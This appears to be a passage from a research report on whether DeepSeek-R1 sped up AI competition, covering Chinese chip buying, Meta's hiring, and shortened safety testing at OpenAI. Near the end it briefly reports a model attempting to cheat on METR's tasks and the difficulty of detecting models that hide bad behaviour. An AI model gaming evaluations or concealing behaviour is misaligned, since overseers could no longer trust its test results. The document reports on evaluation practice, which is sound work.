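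No one can divide the remainder neatly between DeepSeek and the expected ban, because each increased the effect of the other. A company that expected a rush of new users had more reason to fear running out of chips. The purchases by schools and hospitals look like real demand for DeepSeek, since such buyers would have little reason to hoard. The evidence on ByteDance, the largest buyer, suggests stockpiling. *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says* (Chen) relays a Chinese business magazine's account that ByteDance had built up about 100 billion yuan ($13.7 billion) of chips and sold some to its competitors. ByteDance called the report untrue, and the figure is hard to believe if it refers only to H20s, because Nvidia had sold perhaps $17 billion of them to all customers by then. But if ByteDance had even half the reported amount, it must have started buying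 well before R1.

Fear about chip supply was widespread by March. Reuters' *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand* describes a notice, apparently from the server maker H3C, which warned that H20 stocks were nearly gone and blamed geopolitical tension. H3C later denied issuing the notice.

### Running DeepSeek's model or training a competitor

An order for chips is a racing response only if the buyer means to train a competing model. Much of the reported demand was instead for chips to run DeepSeek's models. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance all rent out computing power, and their customers wanted to run R1. Tencent was also testing DeepSeek's models inside WeChat. Buying chips for these purposes helps a company meet demand for a rival's product, but does not directly produce a better model.

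The H20 is better suited to answering users' questions than to training a large model from scratch, because it calculates slowly compared with Nvidia's best chips but has fast memory. Chen reports that many of the early 2025 orders were for an upgraded version with the faster memory of Nvidia's newer chips. Buyers interested mainly in training would have gained less from that upgrade.

Some of the orders could still have supported training. Serving users with H20s frees a company's better chips for research. H20s could also generate the huge numbers of practice answers that reasoning models like R1 produce during training, since that work is much like serving users. ByteDance reportedly offered less than 10 percent of its computing power for sale, so most of its chips were for its own use, but they may have served users rather than trained models, since Doubao alone had 75 million monthly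 users. None of these companies has published how it divided its chips between training models and serving users, so it is unknown how much of the $15.1 billion was a racing response, though it was probably less than half.

### Tencent's spending to late 2026

Tencent's budget is the easiest to check of those announced in early 2025. ByteDance is private and publishes no capital spending figures, and Alibaba's three-year budget runs until early 2028.

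Tencent fell short of its plan, spending about 79 billion yuan in 2025, only slightly more than the 77 billion it spent in 2024 (Reuters, 2026). Even if its revenue had not grown, 13 percent of it would have been about 83 billion yuan. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said spending was below internal expectations because the company could not get enough advanced chips. Lau had an incentive to blame the export rules rather than a change of mind, but the US licence requirement and Nvidia's unshipped orders make his explanation credible.

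The Chinese government also made it harder for companies to get chips. In the summer of 2025, after Nvidia reached a deal with President Trump to resume selling chips in China, China's internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend their purchases over data security concerns, Liu reports in *China Demands Companies to Halt Nvidia Chip Orders Over Security Concerns*. A government determined to win a race in AI training would have had a strong reason to allow the purchases, unless it cared more about building up its own chip industry.

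Tencent's capex then rose steeply in 2026. It spent 166.2 billion yuan in the first nine months, about 179 percent more than a year earlier, according to Eastmoney's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026). It spent 81.4 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole of 2025 and far above the 55.4 billion that forecasters expected. That was 527 percent more than in the third quarter of 2025, but spending in that quarter was unusually low, and the increase over the 2025 quarterly average was smaller, to about four times as much.

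R1 is a poor explanation for spending that came more than eighteen months later. Some of that spending may reflect demand that built up while Tencent couldn't buy chips, but by then the company had also seen many more rival models, including Kimi K3. Tencent also got less computing power for the money than the totals suggest. Its managers said in November 2026 that equipment prices were high and that they had made unusually large advance payments (Zheng, 2026, *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*). Lau said Chinese chips could fully handle running models, but that the shortage of advanced chips was hurting training and Tencent's next model might take longer to arrive. So the export rules have mainly held back training, the work that would count as racing.

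### Rhetoric and behaviour in the US–China race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argued in a 2025 paper that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important ways remains one. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West, often from people who benefit from it. In his view, the real race is among mostly American companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work.

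Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that most influential policy advisers in China doubt that AGI is close. The government, they write, concentrates on spreading AI through the economy, and they see no sign of a state programme like the Manhattan Project. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, adds that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power and that its main AI plan never mentions AGI.

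American claims about China have sometimes gone well beyond the evidence. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public funding to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out, so R1 could not have caused the decision. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, later cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right.

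The best reply is to look at the companies' goals rather than the state's plans. Alibaba calls AGI its primary long-term objective, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have voiced the same ambition. Transformer accepts this but points out that these companies invest far less than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But investment depends on what Chinese companies can obtain as well as on what they want. Tencent meant to spend more in 2025 but could not get the chips, and its later spending suggests that the low figure for 2025 did not reflect a lack of ambition. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, distinguishes two races, one among companies and the other between the superpowers.

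Both sides may be right about different things. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is strong on government policy but much weaker on companies. Tencent's budget shows that the company is in a hurry, but not that it is racing towards AGI, since its managers talk mostly about new products. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still judge that China does not appear bent on such a race, but warn that the United States could provoke one.

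The word "race" can also mislead, because a company that pulls ahead may speed up its competitors instead of leaving them behind. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare argue that this happens often, because knowledge about AI leaks so easily. DeepSeek's open release of R1 is an example.

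## Meta's hiring in 2025

Meta had a particular reason to worry about DeepSeek-R1 because Meta also gave its models away. Its Llama models were among the best available to download until DeepSeek overtook them. In the months after R1, Meta set up teams to study DeepSeek, released a disappointing model of its own, and offered researchers at other companies pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The hiring followed both R1 and Meta's own failure, so the timing alone doesn't show which prompted it.

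| Date | Event | Time since R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2025 | The Information reports that Meta has set up "war rooms" to study DeepSeek | 6 days |
| 5 April 2025 | Meta releases Llama 4 | 11 weeks |
| June 2025 | Meta invests $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data | 5 months |
| 30 June 2025 | Meta creates Meta Superintelligence Labs | 5 months |
| August 2025 | Meta pauses hiring in its AI group | 7 months |
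| October 2025 | Meta cuts about 600 AI jobs | 9 months |
| 8 April 2026 | The new group releases its first model, Muse Spark | Nearly 15 months |

### DeepSeek's influence on Llama 4

*Meta is reportedly scrambling 'war rooms' of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) relays a report by The Information that Meta had four war rooms. Two groups studied how DeepSeek had made its models so cheap to train and run, a third looked into its training data, and a fourth considered how to restructure Llama. Meta replied that it had regularly evaluated all competing models since forming its generative AI group. Meta reallocated engineers' time to the war rooms, but the number of engineers isn't public, and the description of the groups' tasks comes from one unnamed employee.

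DeepSeek may also have changed the design of Llama 4. Earlier Llama models were dense, meaning they used all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek's were mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised parts and so need less computing power. Siegler, in *Meta's 'MoE' Mistake*, quotes a CNBC report from July 2025 in which unnamed people said that Meta had planned a dense Llama 4, that R1 surprised the company, and that it chose mixture-of-experts partly because of DeepSeek. According to The Decoder, The Information had reported before the release that DeepSeek influenced the design. Meta said in its launch statement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, that it had redesigned Llama around mixture-of-experts. It compared one of the new models with DeepSeek-V3 but gave no reason for the redesign.

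The dates make it unlikely that R1 prompted the whole redesign. Meta released two smaller Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, 75 days after R1. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, report that Meta trained both partly on the outputs of Behemoth, a much larger mixture-of-experts model. Behemoth must therefore have been well into training by early April, and Meta probably chose its basic design before R1 came out. DeepSeek-V3, which also used mixture-of-experts, came out almost four weeks before R1 and could have had more influence. R1 could still have changed later decisions about the smaller models.

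### A disappointing model

The Information reported that Meta had already postponed Llama 4 at least twice because it did worse than expected on reasoning and mathematics. Meta then submitted a special version of Maverick, tuned to please human judges, to LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the ordinary version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. Meta postponed Behemoth from April to June and then to "fall or later", according to *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025).

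Patel and colleagues attribute Behemoth's problems mostly to Meta's own technical choices. To save memory, Meta divided long texts into blocks, and in much of the model a token at the start of a block had no access to what came before it. This made long chains of reasoning difficult. Meta also switched to data from its own web crawler partway through training and struggled to clean it, and nobody had the authority to choose between competing research plans. None of these problems came from copying DeepSeek. But Patel and colleagues also say that Meta adopted some design choices without testing them properly. Haste could explain this, and if R1 caused the haste, it made Meta's next model worse.

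### What prompted the hiring

Most of the evidence points to Llama 4 as the immediate trigger for the hiring. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that the recruiting drive came partly from Mark Zuckerberg's frustration with the model, according to Fox Business' *Meta's Zuckerberg aiming to dominate AI race with recruiting push*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in mid-May, a month before the Scale AI deal, Meta was already considering "significant management changes" in the group responsible for Behemoth.

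Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found a startup, gave a similar account to the Financial Times. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying that the team "fudged" Llama 4's results "a little bit" by using different models for different tests. He said that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI group. LeCun had a grievance, since Meta had put him under a much younger manager, and he had done little work on Llama after the first version, but he was senior enough to know how Zuckerberg reacted.

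The evidence that DeepSeek prompted Meta's hiring is weaker. Patel and colleagues, who work for SemiAnalysis, argued in July 2025 that Meta was most alarmed by DeepSeek overtaking it in open-weight models. A year later, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues at the same firm wrote in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (2026) that the "disastrous" release of Llama 4 spurred Zuckerberg to rebuild the organisation. The two explanations are compatible, because people judged Llama 4 against its rivals. Without DeepSeek, Llama 4 Maverick might have been the best open-weight model of its size, and Zuckerberg might have been less upset. But it would still have ranked below older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so Meta would probably have been unhappy with it anyway.

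Some of the expansion was also under way before either event. When Zuckerberg announced Meta's 2025 spending plan on 24 January, he said it would include more AI hires. Patel and colleagues report that Meta leased more data-center capacity in the second half of 2024 than any other hyperscaler and broke ground on its huge Hyperion site in Louisiana at the end of that year. Meta had also been losing AI staff for about a year (Goldman 2025, *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*), so it would have needed to recruit anyway. But an ordinary hiring plan doesn't explain why Meta replaced the leaders of its AI work or why it paid so much.

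### The price of a researcher

Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Kan and colleagues treat the deal as a way to hire Wang and his best staff, while Patel and colleagues think Meta also wanted to fix its problems with data. Zuckerberg had reportedly tried to buy the AI startups Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, but both had refused. In a memo that Fortune (2025) published, he put Wang in charge of Meta Superintelligence Labs, which combined Meta's existing AI teams with a new one formed to build its next models.

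By the end of June, Meta had reportedly recruited at least 14 researchers from rivals, mostly OpenAI, with a few from Anthropic and Google. Zuckerberg planned to hire about 50 people for the new team, according to RetailWire's *Mark Zuckerberg, ‘Frustrated’ by Llama 4, Assembles Meta ‘Superintelligence’ Team* (2025). Patel and colleagues put the typical offer at $200 million over four years and say that some people turned down a billion dollars. LeCun's interview mentions offers of up to $100 million. These are outsiders' accounts of private offers, and actual pay may depend on how long people stay and on Meta's share price.

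If all 50 received $200 million, Meta would pay $10 billion over four years, or $2.5 billion a year. The offers were extraordinary for individuals, but that annual total is about 4 percent of the $60–65 billion Meta planned to spend in 2025 on capital projects, including the computers the recruits would use.

### Why moving researchers may not speed up AI

When a researcher leaves OpenAI for Meta, Meta's staff grows, but the industry has no more researchers than before. Poaching can still change the pace of research if people get more done in their new jobs.

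Suppose a laboratory's monthly output is the square root of the product of its number of researchers and its units of computing power, so each extra researcher adds less unless computing power grows too. The leading laboratory has 400 researchers and a challenger has 100. Each has 400 units of computing power and needs to do 4,800 units of work to reach the same new capability. The challenger then poaches 50 researchers.

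| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's researchers | 400 | 350 |
| Leader's monthly output | 400 | 374 |
| Leader reaches the capability in | 12 months | 12.8 months |
| Challenger's researchers | 100 | 150 |
| Challenger's monthly output | 200 | 245 |
| Challenger reaches the capability in | 24 months | 19.6 months |
| Combined monthly output | 600 | 619 |

Combined output rises by 3 percent because the researchers moved to a laboratory with more computing power per person, and the challenger catches up more than four months sooner. But the leader is still the first to reach the capability, and it now does so about 25 days later. By the definition of acceleration used here, poaching has therefore slowed AI development.

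If the challenger had only 100 units of computing power, the same amount per researcher as the leader, combined output would fall by a little under 1 percent. If the departures disrupted the leader's remaining staff and cut their output by 5 percent, the leader would need 13.5 months, lengthening the delay. New recruits also take time to settle in, as an analyst told Fortune (2025) after Meta reorganised its AI teams again in August.

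Poaching can make the capability arrive sooner if the newcomers spread better methods. In this example, their knowledge would have to raise the challenger's output by a further 63 percent for the challenger to finish within the original 12 months. A smaller gain would still help the challenger, but the leader would finish first. The leader could also replace the people it lost with recruits from universities or other industries, which would increase the total number of AI researchers. Higher pay could attract more people to the field, but training a researcher takes years. According to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs*, OpenAI responded to Meta's offers by "recalibrating" pay. That might keep its researchers from leaving, but it doesn't add new researchers to the field.

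Meta did use computing power to attract researchers. Patel and colleagues describe its recruiting pitch as more computing power per researcher than any rival offered, and they expected the new team to have far more than its predecessor. However, much of this computing power was still being built, and in early 2025 Meta was still spending most of its capital budget on its core business, such as choosing which advertisements to show.

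### Hiring across the industry

Job advertisements don't show a general hiring surge after ChatGPT. Stanford's AI Index for 2024 found that jobs requiring AI skills fell from 2.0 percent of American postings in 2022 to 1.6 percent in 2023, partly because leading AI companies advertised fewer jobs. That fits with Alphabet's job cuts in January 2023. But these figures include many ordinary jobs that require some knowledge of AI, so a laboratory recruiting fifty specialists would hardly affect them.

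OpenAI grew quickly, from about 375 employees in January 2023 to about 770 in November 2023. As with Microsoft's capital spending, the expansion was clearer on the side that released ChatGPT than among the companies it threatened. OpenAI was already growing before ChatGPT, so these two figures don't show that its growth sped up after the release.

Most of the well-documented moves in 2025 were transfers between laboratories. The researchers and engineers whom Kan and colleagues list as notable later hires at Meta all came from OpenAI or from Thinking Machines, a startup that former OpenAI staff founded. Such lists are a poor measure of total hiring because they leave out graduates, contractors and anyone who wasn't already well known. Mercor, a company that hires experts as contractors to write training tasks for AI models, recorded about 2.5 million hours of their work in the second quarter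 of 2026, equal to about 4,800 full-time workers. Those experts came largely from other professions, so they added to the labour going into AI, but more than a year after R1 and with no evident connection to it.

### Fewer staff and new models

Meta had recruited more than 50 AI specialists by the time it paused hiring in August 2025. In October, it cut roughly 600 jobs from older research, product and infrastructure teams in Meta Superintelligence Labs, while the new group building frontier models kept its staff. Meta cut about ten times as many jobs as it had recruited specialists, so it was mainly changing who worked on AI. It recruited from rivals again after the pause, hiring three people from OpenAI's computing team in April 2026, Kan and colleagues report. In May 2026, Meta reassigned about 3,000 engineers to create training tasks for its models.

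Muse Spark came out on 8 April 2026, just over nine months after Meta created the new group. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says the group rebuilt its AI systems from the ground up, faster than in any previous development cycle. But Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025, so its main generations still came out about a year apart. Without the new hires, Meta would probably have released some new model by then, though perhaps a worse one.

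According to *Life After Llama*, Muse Spark led rival models on one health test and one web-research test, but Kan and colleagues report that it trailed two Chinese open-weight models released around the same time, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. An updated version in July still lagged behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a coding test, according to Fortune (2026). Meta reached the frontier on 12 October 2026 with Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which matched or beat the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the benchmarks Meta published (Fried, 2026). That was more than fifteen months after the new group began and almost twenty-one months after R1's release.

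The hires weren't solely responsible for Muse Wonder. Meta trained it at Prometheus, the Ohio site that it had switched to frontier AI work in early 2025, before most of the hires arrived. The new team may have used those computers much better than the old one would have, but nobody outside Meta can separate the effect of the hires from that of the computers. Catching up with rivals also doesn't in itself move the frontier forward, which Meta has a better claim to have done on price. *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), published on 9 November, reports that Meta's Muse Ember model equals the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on a combined set of tests at about a third of the cost.

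Meta also became less open, which may have slowed other developers. Some staff were upset that R1 had used parts of Llama's architecture, according to Newsio (2025), and several of the expensive new hires preferred to keep the next model private. Meta did not release Muse Spark's weights. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that the company returned to open-weight releases on 10 August 2026, when Zuckerberg argued that American companies needed them to compete with China.

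## Safety-testing time at OpenAI and other developers

New chips and new researchers take months to affect a company's models. A company that wants to move faster can shorten safety testing, the period when staff and outside testers examine a trained model before its release. This gets the model to the public sooner without making it more capable, and it raises the chance that a dangerous ability goes unnoticed until people are using the model. On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days.

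### The Financial Times report

TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that the newspaper's eight sources, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had been given "just days" to evaluate new models. Some testers had less than a week to examine o3, the successor to OpenAI's reasoning model o1, before its upcoming release. Testers had up to six months with GPT-4. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites someone familiar with the GPT-4 testing, who said that the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered two months in.

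The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports two further complaints. The first is that testers often examined checkpoints (versions saved partway through development), and OpenAI then kept changing the model. The second is that OpenAI had promised to fine-tune its models (train them further on specialised data) to find out whether they could help someone make a biological weapon, but had done this only with older, less capable models.

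Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. A spokesperson later told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, that OpenAI's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that calling testing reduced wasn't very fair. If automation saved time, the tests presumably did get shorter, so the disagreement is about whether they got worse.

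The report attributed the cuts to competition, but accounts of it name different competitors. The Decoder and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* name Google, Meta and xAI. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) names DeepSeek, though apparently as background, not because a tester mentioned it. One person who knew about the testing of o3 gave a slightly different reason: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". Customers might have wanted o3 quickly even if OpenAI had no rivals. As with the rushed launch of ChatGPT, the people involved would have known more about the deadline than about the reason for it.

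### What each period measures

Some published testing times cover a company's own tests, while others cover access by outsiders, who may have had the finished model or an earlier checkpoint. Much of the evidence on outside access comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a dated list of its evaluations since 2023.

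| Model and release | Who tested it | Reported time | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Testers, not specified further | Up to six months | Pre-release versions |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's safety team | "Little time" | Not reported |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | About ten days | o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini |
| o1, December 2024 | METR, US and UK government institutes | Some time before release | Earlier versions |
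| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | One week | Earlier checkpoint |
| o3, April 2025 | Staff and outside testers | Days, for some under a week | Checkpoints, at least in part |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Some time before release | Pre-release access, with the model's reasoning |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 15 days from first access to release | Early checkpoint, then the final one |
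| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR and others | Before a limited preview, which lasted 13 days | Final version for METR, earlier ones for some others |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Selected organisations | Days between limited and wider release | Released model |

The longest that any tester had with GPT-4 was six months, which may reflect OpenAI's launch plans as much as its caution. OpenAI did not plan to release GPT-4 until early 2023, so testers could keep working while other staff prepared the launch. The figures for o3 are for the testers who had the least time. Comparing the longest access with the shortest exaggerates the change, but a fall from months to days is too large for this to explain all of it.

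The length of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programmers, depends on the start and end dates used. According to its log, METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI said that the second checkpoint was final. A day later it said that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally run its tests again. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November, and OpenAI released the model on 19 November. The evaluation therefore lasted two weeks from first access to release, one week from receipt of the second checkpoint to the draft report, or two days from the bug warning to the draft report.

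Outside testers of the same model can also have different versions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final checkpoint, while SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two pre-release checkpoints and a version without the usual guardrails, according to OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI systems, compared Sol with older models and related checkpoints. Results may depend on the version tested. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two governments' AI safety institutes, warned that an updated version of o1 might give different results from the one they had tested.

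METR takes no payment for this work, but it depends on the companies for access. It evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR (2026) did not change its conclusions in response to OpenAI's review, but noted that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on confidential information.

### Was there a new drop after DeepSeek-R1?

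The Financial Times compared a model from 2023 with one from 2025, which leaves out GPT-4o. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, eight months before DeepSeek-R1, and an earlier press report said the company had given its safety team little time to test it. Windows Central reports that OpenAI sent out invitations to the launch party before the team ran the tests, and quotes a source who said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI was therefore already rushing some tests before R1.

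METR's access doesn't show a clear drop after R1 either. It had about ten days with o1-preview four months before R1, a week with GPT-4.5 five weeks after R1, and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The difference of about three days between the first two is too small to attribute to anything, especially since the models were quite different. However, these figures cover only one outside group, and OpenAI could have cut its internal tests in early 2025 without much change to METR's access. The only evidence that it did comes from the eight sources, whose accounts don't include a comparison with late 2024.

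The 2025 report therefore looks more like evidence of a continuing trend than of a response to R1. Competition may still be partly responsible. OpenAI announced GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference, and a company that picks its launch date to upstage a rival has to fit its tests into the time left. Google had loosened its risk reviews within weeks of ChatGPT's release. If several companies are always about to release something, testing time can shrink over two years without any one release causing it.

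Outside testers also gained kinds of access that a count of testing days doesn't measure. For GPT-5, OpenAI let METR use automated review of the model's reasoning and answered a checklist of questions about how it had trained the model, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also shared reports of the model misbehaving inside the company. Testers could learn more in a week with this information than in a month of sending questions to a finished model.

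### Other reasons for shorter tests

OpenAI's more frequent releases may help explain the shorter testing times. GPT-4o came out fourteen months after GPT-4, but o1-preview, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3 all came out within about seven months, and GPT-5.2 came out 22 days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Testing each model for six months would have meant testing several at once, and some would have been out of date before their tests ended. Smaller steps may also need less testing. METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, partly because METR could build on its earlier, more thorough assessment. But competition may be one reason OpenAI released models so often, so the two explanations overlap.

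Developers can also save time by reusing earlier test results. OpenAI ran some of its o1 tests on a near-final checkpoint and judged that the results still applied to the released model, because later training had only made it better at following instructions and formats, according to the system card reproduced in *Scope of testing*. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked that attacks found in earlier testing periods no longer worked and then ran new automated attacks. Reusing results is safe if the new model is similar to the one tested, but riskier after a large jump in ability, when the old results are least informative.

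Automation can also fit a lot of testing into a few days. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on A100 chips to look for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards, which 10,000 chips could complete in less than three days. A tester typing questions in 2023 could not have done this much in six months. The best attack OpenAI found initially succeeded on 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after the company strengthened the safeguards.

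Some tests still need people and time. METR could not confidently put an upper limit on what o1-preview could do, because small changes to the software around the model improved its results and many of its failures looked fixable. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR wrote that it had tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini "in a relatively short time" with simple tools and would expect better scores with more effort. Hurried tests like these tend to underestimate what a model can do, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

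More testing time would not solve every problem. METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person about 11 hours. The estimate rose above 270 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as successes, and METR considered neither figure reliable. It also said that it could not tell from an ordinary pre-release test whether models were learning to hide bad behaviour, because that would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

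### Late and missing safety reports

The Financial Times report came in a month when several developers were late with their safety reports. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one in mid-April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. Obsolete noted that OpenAI had also released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing its safety report, which did call the product a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people considered the best model available, in late March and still had not published a safety report for it by mid-April. Fortune reported that this broke commitments Google had made to the White House and at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

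A late report doesn't prove that testing was short. Google could have tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for months and been slow to write up the results, but outsiders had no way to check. Missing reports still matter to competition because a company that can launch without publishing anything has one less reason to wait for its testers to finish.

Anthropic was more punctual than Google that spring, publishing a system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the day it released the model, 24 February 2025. METR's list dates its own report on Claude 3.7 to 4 April, more than five weeks after the release, and its report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet came four months after that model. METR's reports on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5 came out on the day of release. METR may have given Anthropic its findings privately much sooner, and publication dates don't show how long either company spent on its own tests,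 so they can't establish whether Anthropic tested for longer than OpenAI.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

On 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out how it tests for catastrophic dangers and what it must do about them. The company wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) report that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, said "the race to the bottom is speeding up". They also report that the critic Gary Marcus called the change a sign that competitive pressure, not safety, governs OpenAI's decisions.

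The framework attaches conditions to the clause. OpenAI must:

- rigorously confirm that a rival has released such a system
- judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledge the change publicly
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's

The rationale for the clause is that one company's safeguards prevent less harm once a dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it would partly work. If two companies followed the rule honestly, they could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to remain more protective than the other. But the least careful developer would still determine how far everyone else could lower their safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

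The clause concerns safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, not the length of tests. It also can't have caused the short tests that the Financial Times described, because they took place before OpenAI published it. OpenAI released o3, the first model under the updated framework, one day after publishing the framework. Another change is more directly relevant to testing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, tests that OpenAI had reportedly been skipping for its newer models. Adler was still happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework.

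The written clause is better evidence of OpenAI's thinking than an anonymous account of a deadline, because in it the company stated in advance that a competitor's conduct could change its own safety requirements. OpenAI also has to announce any use of the clause, so outsiders should be able to tell when it has been used.

### An experiment on falling behind

Companies rarely admit to cutting tests because of a rival, so researchers have tried to study the pressure to do so with an experimental game. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online and had them play in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately,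 for example 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe opponent. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points.

A winner could also lose everything. The probability was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds would have a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

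The data did not support the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent (p = 1), and their appetite for risk in a separate task did not predict their choices. The results about rivalry come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns after the planned tests:

| Situation | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe | Example, starting from 50 percent | p-value |
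|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent chose Unsafe in the last round | 1.8 times as high | 65 percent | 0.002 |
| The player is one step further behind | 1.3 times as high | 57 percent | 0.048 |

These figures come from the fullest statistical model and apply to players who had just chosen Safe. The second row also assumes that the opponent had just chosen Safe. The effect of the opponent's last move is fairly solid, since it appears in every version of the analysis. The effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It was no longer statistically significant when the model left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect is reversed, with those further behind slightly less likely to choose Unsafe again.

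Even the solid result is hard to apply to OpenAI. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that the associations between one round and the next are not causal. The players could see whether their opponent had just been careful, whereas AI companies seldom know how long a competitor tested a model. A risky choice in the game endangered only the player who made it, while a dangerous AI model could harm people outside the company. The players had no regulators, no reputation to protect and no colleagues who might object or leak. The experiment makes it more believable that people copy a rival's risky behaviour, but it doesn't help estimate how many days of testing a company would give up.

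### Longer tests and delays in 2026

Developers slowed some releases in 2026 despite competition. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June but at first gave it only to a small group of trusted partners while testing continued. General release followed on 9 July, after what OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) calls the company's "most extensive evaluation period yet". OpenAI did not say how long that period lasted, so it can't be compared with GPT-4's six months. The US government had asked for the limited preview, so the 13-day wait is better evidence of a government's influence over a company than of OpenAI's own willingness to delay a release.

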